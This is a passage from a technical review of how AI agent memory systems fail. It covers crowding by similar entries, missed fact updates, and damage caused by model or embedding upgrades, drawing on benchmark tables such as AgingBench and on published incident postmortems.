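where *c*₁ and *c*ₖ are the first and last checkpoints, and Acc(*c*) is the accuracy at checkpoint *c* on those sampled facts whose values are still in memory. A text search decides which facts count, as it does for the loss measure. The result is averaged over timelines.

| Memory system | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
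|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A-Mem | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| MemoryOS | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LightMem | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| SimpleMem | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Mem0 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Self-managed notebook | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Summarize | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
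| Consolidating | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Plain retrieval lost 37 points with both GPT models. The standard error is about 4 points, so a drop that large can't be due to chance, but the difference between it and HippoRAG 2's 30-point drop could be.

For systems that keep raw passages, the measure compares the same eight facts per timeline at both checkpoints. For systems that lose facts, it compares different sets, which can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a memory holds eight facts at first and the agent gets six right, an accuracy of 75%. The memory then loses two facts, and the agent's answers about the other six stay the same. If the agent had gotten the two lost facts wrong, accuracy rises to 100%, and crowding appears to have eased, with a gain of 25 points. If it had gotten them right, accuracy falls to 67%, and crowding appears to have lowered accuracy by 8 points.

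The bias could be large for the systems that rewrite their summaries. With GPT-6 Luna, the Consolidating system still had only about four of the 144 facts sampled across all 18 timelines at session 50. Its crowding score of 0.17 is therefore almost no evidence of how much crowding occurred. Comparing only the facts that were in memory at both checkpoints would remove this bias but leave few facts to compare.

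### Does a better reader help?

If the errors came from the reader model confusing the user's facts with other people's, a more capable model should correct most of them. Zhu and colleagues asked five models the same questions about simple facts at session 50, once with the full history in the prompt and once with plain retrieval.

| Reader | Full history | Plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 58% |
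| GPT-5 nano | 32% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 69% |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude Haiku 5.5 adds 89 points when the model gets the full history, but only 11 with plain retrieval. Given the full history, including the similar entries, Haiku 5.5 can almost always distinguish the user's facts from other people's. Its errors with plain retrieval must therefore come mostly from what the search returns.

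GPT-4o mini, by contrast, does far better with a few search results than with the full history, so the reader is a plausible cause of the error when a weak model has to work through a long context. The full history is also much longer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of similar entries from the effect of length.

Even a strong reader can't be fully ruled out as a cause of errors, because in this test it also writes the search queries. Some of Haiku 5.5's 11-point gain may come from better queries. SimpleMem also has the model plan the search and check the results, and the drop caused by crowding shrank from 0.29 with GPT-4o mini to 0.04 with Haiku 5.5. But the same model also writes SimpleMem's memories, so better-written entries may account for part of that improvement.

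### Why the user may not notice

In the plain RAG runs with GPT-4o mini, Zhu and colleagues found that the agent rarely admitted when it couldn't find a fact, and that it gave another person's value more often as the history grew. The user sees a plausible library number in the usual format and no sign that the search missed the right one.

The prompt probably made this worse. It told the model to reply with only the requested name or number, and included no instruction for when the memory didn't contain the answer. Zhu and colleagues accept that this made the model less likely to decline, and also found that the tendency varies between models. An assistant allowed to say "I don't know" might do so more often, but it would first have to detect that the numbers it was given all belong to other people.

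An answer that uses a similar entry isn't proof of crowding either, since the notebook in the VelvetEssence example kept giving other people's brands after it had deleted the right one. In the library case, the developer should first check that 46912 is in the store and still linked to the user, and then look at what the search returned. If the number is missing from the results, the developer can copy the store, replace the relatives' numbers with unrelated text, and ask the same question again. If the copy gives the right answer over a few runs, that suggests crowding. Raising the number of search results is easier but less informative, because it can also bring in a passage that ranked low only because its wording didn't match the question.

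## The fact changed and the agent missed it

When a user changes gyms or offices, the conversation history contains several values for the same fact, and only the latest is current. If the agent answers with an earlier value, the user can see that the answer is out of date, but it is harder to find out what happened to the newer one.

### Four ways to give an old answer

In one AgingBench history, the user mentions a new coworking space called QuirkHub in session 2, and a move to ZenCubicle in session 7. If the agent still answers QuirkHub after session 8, any of these could be the reason:

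| What went wrong | What the store holds | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never stored the update | QuirkHub | QuirkHub |
| The search missed the update | Both, with their dates | QuirkHub |
| The reader chose the old value | Both, with their dates | Both |
| The agent merged the update badly | A damaged record, such as QuirkHub with the date of the second move | The damaged record |

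A developer can usually tell these apart by searching the store for ZenCubicle and then checking what reached the reader. The search is less useful when an old value becomes current again. In the library card example, the user switches from 46912 to the uncle's 98723 and then back. A search for 46912 succeeds whether or not the agent recorded the switch back, because the number has been in the store since the first session. The developer has to look for a dated record of the switch back.

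*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its test, which gives models no memory, a correct memory, a memory with only the outdated value, or a memory with both values. A model can choose wrongly between the values only when it has both, because with only the old one it can at best doubt it.

### Version chains and controls

AgingBench tests updates with version chains, in which each new value of an attribute replaces the previous one. The main 50-session histories have three chains of 24 versions each.

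The same histories contain the control attributes, which the user states only once. In session 5 of the example, the user says, "My nutritionist has changed to Zorbina recently," and never names another nutritionist. The questions have the same form: "What is my current coworking space?" and "Who is my current nutritionist?"

If the agent names the right nutritionist but gives an old coworking space, ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation. Forgetting should have removed the nutritionist too, and probably sooner, since the user mentioned her only once, near the start. The two questions are worded the same way, so confusion over the word "current" can't explain the error either.

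The control doesn't rule out every cause other than a missed update. By session 50, the history contains 23 old coworking spaces and no other nutritionists, so the two questions also differ in how many entries resemble the answer. A stricter control would be a question about an unchanged attribute, with 23 similar values in the history that belong to other people.

### How often the systems gave an old value

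AgingBench's measure of missed updates is the stale rate,

(1/|*V*|) Σ stale_v(*c*ₖ)

where *V* is the set of changing attributes in a timeline, and stale_v is 1 if the answer about attribute *v* at the last checkpoint names a version other than the current one, and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues average it over timelines.

| Memory system | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
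|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| A-Mem | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| MemoryOS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| LightMem | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| SimpleMem | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Mem0 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Self-managed notebook | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Summarize | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
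| Consolidating | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With GPT-6 Luna, MemoryOS gave an old value for 85% of the changing attributes and Consolidating for 4%. The standard errors are about 5 and 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap. But Consolidating also lost 97% of the facts that never changed.

Its design suits attributes that change often. It keeps the latest session word for word, and its prompt asks for the most recent value of anything that changed. With 24 versions in 50 sessions, the user states a new value about every second session, so the current value is nearly always recent. Neither feature helps preserve a fact that the user states only once, in the first eight sessions. The controls show this weakness. With GPT-4o mini, Consolidating kept track of the changing attributes but lost the unchanging ones.

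The stale rate also counts only answers that give an old value. If the agent has lost an attribute and replies "unknown", the answer is wrong but not stale. A low stale rate can therefore mean that the agent remembers neither the old value nor the new one.

Switching to a stronger model lowered the stale rate most in some of the systems where the model also writes the memory. The notebook's rate fell from 0.50 with GPT-4o mini to 0.06 with GPT-6 Luna, and SimpleMem's fell from 0.43 to 0.09. In plain RAG, where the model only searches and reads, the rate barely changed.

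### More versions than one search can return

In the 200-session runs, Zhu and colleagues varied how many versions each attribute had and asked GPT-6 Luna for each attribute's current value, its previous value, and the number of versions. The last two are derived state, meaning the agent has to work them out from the history of updates.

| Versions | Current value, plain retrieval | Current value, full history | Previous value, plain retrieval | Previous value, full history | Count, plain retrieval | Count, full history |
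|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Accuracy on the controls stayed at 0.96 or above throughout.

The agent almost always found the current version when there were six or ten versions, few enough to fit in the ten passages that one search returns. When there were 20, it found the current one about half the time.

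The drop is close to what random selection would produce. Ten versions picked at random would include the current one 50% of the time with 20 versions and 33% with 30, and the scores were 0.53 and 0.32. The reader needs the last two versions to name the previous one, and a random ten would include both 24% of the time with 20 versions and 10% with 30. The scores were 0.21 and 0.08. So the search was apparently no more likely to return newer values than older ones, and letting the reader search again helped little.

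Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, also found that embedding search doesn't favor the current version of a fact, this time with far fewer versions. The test uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for, with an average of about two values per fact. The top search result was out of date for 53% of the test questions, because "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about Sagan's team roughly equally well.

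In AgingBench's main results, every changing attribute has 24 versions. That leaves more old values than a search can return, so the search may miss the current one. Plain retrieval would probably give far fewer stale answers about a user who has changed offices three times, as long as the model answering the question gets several results with their dates.

Better retrieval alone wouldn't make agents count versions correctly. With 30 versions and the full history in its context, GPT-6 Luna still named the current value 83% of the time but counted the versions correctly only 6% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents may need to maintain such values explicitly as they write to memory, for example by adding one to a counter at every move. That would work only for counts that the developer expected someone to ask about.

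The full-history figures come from just 36 questions each, and GPT-6 Luna ran at low reasoning effort. A model that reasoned longer, or used a program to count, might do much better.

### When the reader receives both values

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested whether a model uses an update that is in front of it. They took 74 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a test in which numbered statements contradict earlier ones and the higher number is always right. For each question, they gave the model four statements in two versions:

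- the latest statement and three unrelated ones
- the latest statement, the obsolete one and two of the same unrelated ones

Everything else stayed the same, including the prompt's statement that higher numbers replace lower ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered 100% of the questions correctly in the first version and 44.6% in the second. Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated value.

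Because the number of statements was the same, extra text can't explain the drop. But the obsolete statements often agreed with common knowledge, and the updates contradicted it. For example, one memory correctly lists Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then lists Thomas Kyd instead. A model that answers Beaumarchais may be relying on its training data rather than missing the update. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names to separate the two explanations. A user's coworking space or library number wouldn't be in the training data, so the drop could be smaller for a personal assistant.

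*When Old Facts Return* (2026) found that accuracy fell when the context included an old value, even when the context said which value was old. On 130 questions about current values, accuracy was 95.4% when the context held only the current value and 84.6% when it said that the value "was A; is now B." The share of stale answers rose from 0.8% to 14.6%.

Dates can make a large difference when a memory system keeps old versions of a fact. Murshed compared two systems that returned the same first statement for each of 468 test questions, and that statement was current 98.9% of the time. One system overwrote older versions, while the other kept them, so they filled some of the remaining four places in its results. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the system that overwrote old versions and 32.7% with the one that kept them. GLM-4.6 answered 97.9% and 68.4%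 correctly with the same two systems.

When Murshed added the year to each statement, Qwen2.5-14B scored 98.3% with both systems, and GLM-4.6 scored 97.2% and 95.7%. Most of the errors therefore came from a missing date rather than from misreading, because a reader can't tell which of two undated sentences naming different teams is current.

Without dates, the order of the results also mattered. Sorting ordinary search results with the newest first made Qwen2.5-14B's answers 22.9 points less accurate than leaving them unsorted. When Murshed put the oldest first instead, the answers became 13.9 points more accurate. The model seems to have treated the last statement in the list as the most recent.

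### Retrieval or use?

Zhu and colleagues link missed updates mainly to the use stage, but in their results many occur at retrieval. Both can be right, since the stage can vary with the reader and the question.

AgingBench's results suggest that retrieval is the main cause of wrong answers about the current value. With 30 versions, GPT-6 Luna was right 83% of the time with the full history and 32% with plain retrieval. At least 51 of the 68 points lost must therefore come from what the search returned, and at most 17 from the reader. The reader's task in AgingBench is also fairly easy, because the search results are dated and the prompt includes an instruction to use the most recent version.

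An error at the use stage is a better explanation when the model reading the memories is weak or the memories have no dates. It is also a better explanation for the counting questions, which GPT-6 Luna failed even with every update in its context.

An agent completing a task may ignore an update it has already retrieved. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that use tools to complete tasks. On the hardest tasks, the agent retrieved the latest value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval hardly changed this. The count doesn't separate agents that used an older value from those that used no memory at all, so it's evidence that agents fail to use what they retrieve, but not necessarily that they rely on outdated values.

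Old versions of a fact can push the current one out of the search results, just as other people's values can. The fix can be different, though, because a developer can remove an old coworking space from the search but has to keep the uncle's library number in case the user asks for it.

### Updates that damage the record

An agent can retire an old value only if it recognises that the old and new statements are about the same fact. Many systems do this by checking whether the new statement is similar enough to a stored one. In StaleBench, a memory of this kind ranked the current value first for 85.9% of questions when every statement used the person's full name, but for only 51.3% when later statements used short forms, such as a surname. A memory with perfect matching also fell, from 97.9% to 82.7%, so some of the drop comes from the search.

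An agent can also delete the wrong facts when it updates its memory. Murshed rebuilt the published method ERASE, which finds the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6 making these decisions, 98% of the final answers were correct. With Qwen2.5-14B, the method deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts in the test, the search then returned neither the old version nor the new one.

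Graphiti, another memory system, had the opposite problem. It correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use those marks. The reader answered 59.3% of questions correctly with the default search and 89.3% when Murshed put the valid facts first. A better model for writing memories would have fixed little, because the writing stage had already handled most updates correctly.

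These trials of complete systems used 150 facts and one reader, so they are better evidence of how an update can fail than of how often each system fails.

Correcting a fact can also leave behind a conclusion the agent drew from it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured this with 462 questions asked after a correction. Accuracy was 90.7% when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% without it. Accuracy was 99.1% with an unrelated conclusion of the same form and length in its place, so the drop came from the outdated conclusion's content, not the extra text. The longer the error went uncorrected, the more conclusions the agent built on it, and the less it helped to correct only the original fact.

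### Does Mem0 update its memories?

Two papers appear to disagree about whether Mem0 performs updates. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) examined 11,651 memories that Mem0 wrote from 55 histories and found that every operation was an addition. Deng and colleagues found both updates and deletions in Mem0's logs, and deletions made up 1.02% of operations.

The difference is almost certainly the software version. According to Mem0, its older algorithm could update or delete memories, while the new one only adds facts. Mem0 dates the new algorithm to April 2026 and introduced it in version 2.0.0 of its Python package. Murshed confirmed the change by running version 0.1.118, which decided whether to add or update, and version 2.0.11, which didn't. Behnam and Wang used version 2.0.18, while the operations that Deng and colleagues recorded fit the older design.

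AgingBench tested Mem0 version 1.0.11, which still updates and deletes stored facts, so the stale rates it reports, from 0.22 to 0.87, don't apply to the current version. Only the older design has a model compare each new fact with five stored ones.

The older updates sometimes changed a memory's label but left the old text in place. When Murshed ran version 0.1.118 with Qwen2.5-14B, the label on the top memory pointed to the current statement for 91.3% of questions, but the text gave the current value for only 57.3%. Deng and colleagues found a similar fault, in which an update gave a memory a new time but left its content unchanged, making an old address, for example, hard for any reader to recognise as old.

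An add-only memory avoids this kind of damage, but it keeps the old value, which the search and the reader must then handle. In Murshed's test, a reader given five memories answered 72.0% of questions correctly with the older version and 62.7% with the newer one. Neither version returned a date showing when a fact was valid.

Mem0 reports the opposite on LongMemEval, where its score rose from 67.8 to 94.4 with the new algorithm. That figure comes from its paid platform with up to 200 memories retrieved per question, which makes the current value much less likely to be missing. Most LongMemEval questions also aren't about changed facts. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and a developer whose users often change their details should probably give more weight to a test of updates.

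### When old memories are worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues found in *TEPA* (2026) that an agent can do worse with outdated memories than with no memory. In their main test, the agent picks a tool for each task and remembers which tools worked. Partway through the test, the right tool for a task changes without warning.

After the change, an agent that kept every memory succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, and one with no memory succeeded in 30.9%. An agent that kept only the latest success for each kind of task also succeeded in 21.0%, because the old success stayed in memory until the agent happened to find the new tool. TEPA, the paper's own method, reached 95.0%. It removes a memory from the search after repeated failures and keeps it in an archive.

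When user preferences had reversed, the agent that kept every memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% with no memory and 87.2% with TEPA. Over the whole run, TEPA did no better than having no memory, so its main benefit there was to prevent the harm caused by outdated memories.

These tests used fixed programs instead of a language model to make the choices. The programs followed whatever the memory supplied, whereas a language model might notice a conflict or ignore a bad memory. Zhou and colleagues tested a language model on MemoryAgentBench, the source of the Beaumarchais question. It answered 58.3% of questions correctly when the memory kept every statement and 89.0% when new values replaced old ones. They didn't report a score without memory.

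They give a simple condition for when memory does net harm:

ξη > *b*

Here ξ is the probability that the search returns an outdated value, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and *b* is the benefit from memories that are still correct. For example, if the search returns an old value 60% of the time and the agent follows it half of those times, outdated memories lower accuracy by 30 points. The memory does net harm unless its correct entries raise accuracy by at least as much.

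How much outdated notes can hurt an agent depends on what it could do without memory. If it can try another tool, or read the user's preference from the current conversation, it may do better without the notes. But an agent can't name the user's coworking space without memory, so outdated notes can't lower accuracy on that question, though they can make the agent give a wrong address when it would otherwise have asked.

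## Someone changed the system

Sometimes the user's facts stay the same but the developer changes the agent. The developer may replace a model, edit a prompt, rebuild the search index or move the memory store to other software. If the agent then gives the wrong library number, the user will think it forgot, even if the correct number is still in the store.

These are some of the ways a change can produce that wrong number:

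| Change | What can go wrong | Is 46912 still in the store? |
|---|---|---|
| New model writing the memory | The model leaves the number out when it next rewrites the notes | No |
| New reader | The model answers without searching, or misreads notes that the old model understood | Yes |
| Edited prompt | The model records less, or answers differently from the same notes | Depends on which prompt |
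| New embedding model | The search compares new vectors with old ones and misses the right passage | Yes |
| Compaction | A summary replaces the old notes and omits the number | Only if an archive exists |
| Flush | Someone empties part of the store | No |
| Migration | The number reaches the new store without its owner or date, or doesn't reach it at all | Perhaps, as bare text |

### Why the date of a drop is weak evidence

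A sudden drop in accuracy suggests a single event, while a slow decline suggests that the history is growing and more entries are competing with the right one. It's reasonable to start by checking what changed on the day the trouble began, but the timing can mislead, because a single event can cause a slow decline and a growing history can cause a sudden drop.

A sudden loss can happen even when nobody has changed the system. In the VelvetEssence example, a length limit cut the brand out of one memory, and a single update deleted most of the other. If the developer had installed a new model that week, the model would have looked like the cause.

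A harmful change can also take effect slowly. A new model damages old notes only as it rewrites them, and the user may not ask about a lost fact until weeks later.

A later change can also make an older fault much more visible. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes one such case. On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, caused many more requests to be misrouted. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

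Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to such an ordinary change. Undoing only that change would probably have brought the share back to around 0.8%, and the problem would have seemed solved even though the original error was still there.

### Running the same history with and without the change

The effect of a change is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Zhu and colleagues estimate this with a paired control, in which two runs have the same history and the same memory up to session 30. After that, the original model keeps writing the memory in one run, while a different model from the same family takes over in the other. The original model reads the memory in both runs.

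The event loss is

(1/|*F*₁|) Σ (control_f(*c*ₖ) − event_f(*c*ₖ))

where *F*₁ is the set of sampled facts that were in memory at the first checkpoint, session 8. Each term in the brackets is 1 if the value of fact *f* is still in that run's memory at the last checkpoint, and 0 if it isn't. For example, if eight facts were in memory at session 8, and the control run keeps six of them and the changed run keeps four, the event loss is 0.25. Ordinary loss through rewriting occurs in both runs, so the subtraction removes it. A negative result means that the new model preserved facts that the old one would have lost.

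The change made a large difference only in the three systems that put their whole memory in the prompt:

| Memory system | GPT-4o mini, then GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna, then GPT-4o mini | Haiku 4.5, then Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, then Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed notebook | −0.21 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Summarize | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Consolidating | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.64 | −0.04 |

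The largest loss followed a change that most developers would call an upgrade. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the strongest reader in the full-history comparison, but when it replaced Haiku 4.5 in the Consolidating memory, the memory kept 64 percentage points fewer of its early facts than it would have with the older model.

The loss fits the results from when each model did all the writing from the start, in which Haiku 5.5 lost far more of the facts than Haiku 4.5. Zhu and colleagues find that a memory that rewrites itself generally moves toward the level the new model reaches on its own, whether that is better or worse. The notebook gained 21 points when GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o mini. The gain was probably limited because GPT-4o mini had already deleted many of the facts by session 30.

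A score near zero doesn't always mean that a memory survives a change well. Consolidating scored −0.01 when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Luna had already lost nearly all the facts, so few remained for the new model to lose.

The systems that search their memory had an event loss between −0.01 and 0.03. Plain RAG has no model writing its store, and the others leave most old entries alone. These scores are good evidence that old memories survive the change. But the facts tested all come from the first eight sessions, so the scores don't measure how well the new model records what the user says after session 30.

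The results also vary widely between timelines. For Summarize with GPT-6 Luna, the loss averaged 0.24 over 18 timelines, with a standard deviation of 0.50. That average is only about twice its standard error of 0.12. The notebook's gain of 0.21 is more certain, with a standard error of about 0.07. Zhu and colleagues give no standard deviations for the Claude models, where the loss of 0.64 comes from 12 timelines. Even with a standard deviation of 0.50, the standard error would be only about 0.14, so chance is unlikely to explain a loss that large.

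In a single timeline, though, one unlucky rewrite could cause the difference between the runs, since even two runs with the same model can diverge. A developer with one damaged store would need to repeat both runs several times.

Zhu and colleagues also list flushes and migrations as operational changes, but they tested only replacing the writing model. A developer therefore can't use their results to judge how risky it is to move a store to new software.

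### Crossing two writers with two readers

A developer who upgrades an agent often replaces the writer and the reader together, because the same model does both jobs. If accuracy then falls, the cause could be either the writing or the reading. To find out which, a researcher can have the old and new models each write a memory from the same history, then have each model read both memories.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, did this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. When the memory consisted of notes that a model had written, accuracy was:

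| | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. Which model wrote the notes mattered much more than which model read them. The two models scored almost the same when reading Qwen's notes.

Suppose a developer switches from Llama to Qwen but keeps the old notes. Accuracy falls from 37.6% to 33.9%. The cause is the old notes rather than the new reader, since Qwen answered 91% of the questions correctly when it had the full history, compared with 71% for Llama. Of the 13.3 points, users would notice only the 3.7-point drop. The rest is an improvement the developer never gets.

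Missing content explains Qwen's lower accuracy with Llama's notes better than Llama's style does. In an earlier calibration, Llama's notes had kept 64.5% of the evidence that the questions needed, while Qwen's had kept 85.6%. To test whether style was the problem, Goyal and Ray had Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in its own words, and accuracy fell by another 1.2 points.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found a somewhat different pattern in coding agents. The agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but each model did best with its own. The memories contained general lessons about coding and the test environment. Such lessons may depend more on the habits of the model that uses them than a library number does.

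The effect of changing the writer almost disappeared when Goyal and Ray used a fixed format. Each model had to store facts as a subject, a relation from a set list and a value, and accuracy changed by about 0.1 points at most. But they had designed the format around the kinds of events the questions covered, and a real user will mention things that the format doesn't cover.

### A new embedding model with old vectors

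Changing the embedding model changes how the search finds stored text, though the text itself stays the same. Two embedding models can turn the same sentence into quite different vectors (lists of numbers), so the distance between a vector from one model and a vector from the other may mean little. The developer should therefore compute new vectors for the whole store. This takes time when the store is large, and a developer may be tempted to do it gradually.

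Goyal and Ray tested a half-finished upgrade of the embedding model bge-large-en from version 1.0 to version 1.5. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the database accepted a mixture of the two and raised no error.

| Index | Right passage found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All old vectors | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| Half old, half new | 52.1% | 47.5% |
| All new vectors | 60.0% | 54.5% |

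The half-finished index scored higher than the old one but seven points lower than a complete new one. A developer who compared only before and after would think the upgrade had worked. Some users may also have lost answers they used to get, even though average accuracy rose.

A different mistake is to use the new model for questions but leave all the stored vectors unchanged. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) simulated this with three collections of a million texts. The search kept only 59% to 72% of the recall it would have had with a complete new index. Vejendla counted a result as right if the new model would have returned it, so these figures measure agreement with the new model, not correct answers. A small program that translates the new question vectors into the old format brought recall back to between 95% and 99%.

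In the library case, a text search would find 46912 in the store, with its owner and date. To test the index, the developer can copy the store, recompute all its vectors with the new model, and repeat the question. This is cheap for a single user. In Goyal and Ray's test, it cost about 1.3 cents per history and restored accuracy to the level of a newly built index every time.

### Several changes behind one complaint

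In spring 2026, many users reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | The model thought less before answering |
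| A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | The model seemed forgetful and repeated itself |
| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | The quality of its code fell |

The second change came closest to real forgetting. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by clearing old reasoning once, but the software cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The software had stopped sending the model part of the session's history, although the model hadn't forgotten anything and no one had deleted a stored memory.

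A user who complained on April 1 could have been affected by the lower effort, the missing reasoning or both. When Anthropic restored the higher effort on April 7, the missing reasoning would have kept causing forgetfulness in affected sessions for three more days. Someone could easily have concluded, wrongly, that effort had nothing to do with the complaints.

The forgetfulness was also hard to reproduce. It began only after an hour's break, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

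The August 2025 incident had a similar mixture of causes. While the routing error was sending requests to the wrong servers, a second fault put occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a third sometimes discarded the most likely next word. According to Anthropic, engineers had removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, and its removal exposed a deeper bug. The faults affected different models and platforms, so some users had serious trouble while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the faults on the same day that it announced fixes.

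OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew similar complaints that autumn. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large fault. The team blamed several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction.

These are companies' accounts of their own failures, and outsiders can't check most of the details. But they give a good reason to keep looking after finding the first plausible change, because each fault explained only some of the complaints, and fixing one would have left the others.

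### Undoing a change and keeping a reference copy

A developer who suspects a change can undo it and see whether the error goes away. If it does, the developer can reapply the change and see whether the error returns. If it returns, the developer has much better evidence that the change caused it than if they had only undone the change, because something else may have fixed the error on the same day.

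This works well for a reader, an answering prompt or a search index, as long as the developer uses the same copy of the store each time. Anthropic ran a related test on Claude Code's system prompt, removing individual lines to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both performed 3% worse with the line that limited length. Weeks of earlier testing on a narrower set of evaluations had found no problem, so the choice of test questions mattered as much as the method.

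Undoing a change to the writer is harder, because the damage stays in the store. If a new model deletes 46912 in April and the developer brings back the old model in May, the number will still be missing. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the new model wasn't the cause. For a fair test, the developer also has to return the store to its state before the change, then replay the later sessions with each model.

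Recovery may be impossible without an old copy of the store or the original conversations. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes by rewriting them without the history. The rewritten notes did not reach 90% of the accuracy of notes the new model wrote from scratch for any of the 48 histories, in either direction. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases. Llama never did, because every attempt hit its output limit before finishing.

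A developer can also keep a frozen copy of the old agent, with its model version, prompts, index and store, and regularly ask it the same questions as the live one. If only the live agent gets worse, the cause is something that differs between them. If both get worse, the cause is probably something they share, such as the provider's servers. Keeping the same model version doesn't prevent changes to those servers. The faults of August 2025 affected models that Anthropic had already released, and the models' names didn't change.

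A developer who only wants to catch a collapse in accuracy can use a small set of questions. Goyal and Ray used 20 questions to predict accuracy on the other 140, and their predictions were off by about 10 points on average. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, but not the 3.7-point drop in the Llama example.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

Even a comparison between fixed versions can mislead when the questions are badly chosen. In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

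In the original test, all 500 numbers given to GPT-4 were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. The March version often listed the divisors it needed to try, then gave an answer without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's usual guess had changed, not its ability. They distinguish a model's capability, which comes mostly from its expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change considerably.

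Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its score was close to the 50% it would have got by calling every number composite.

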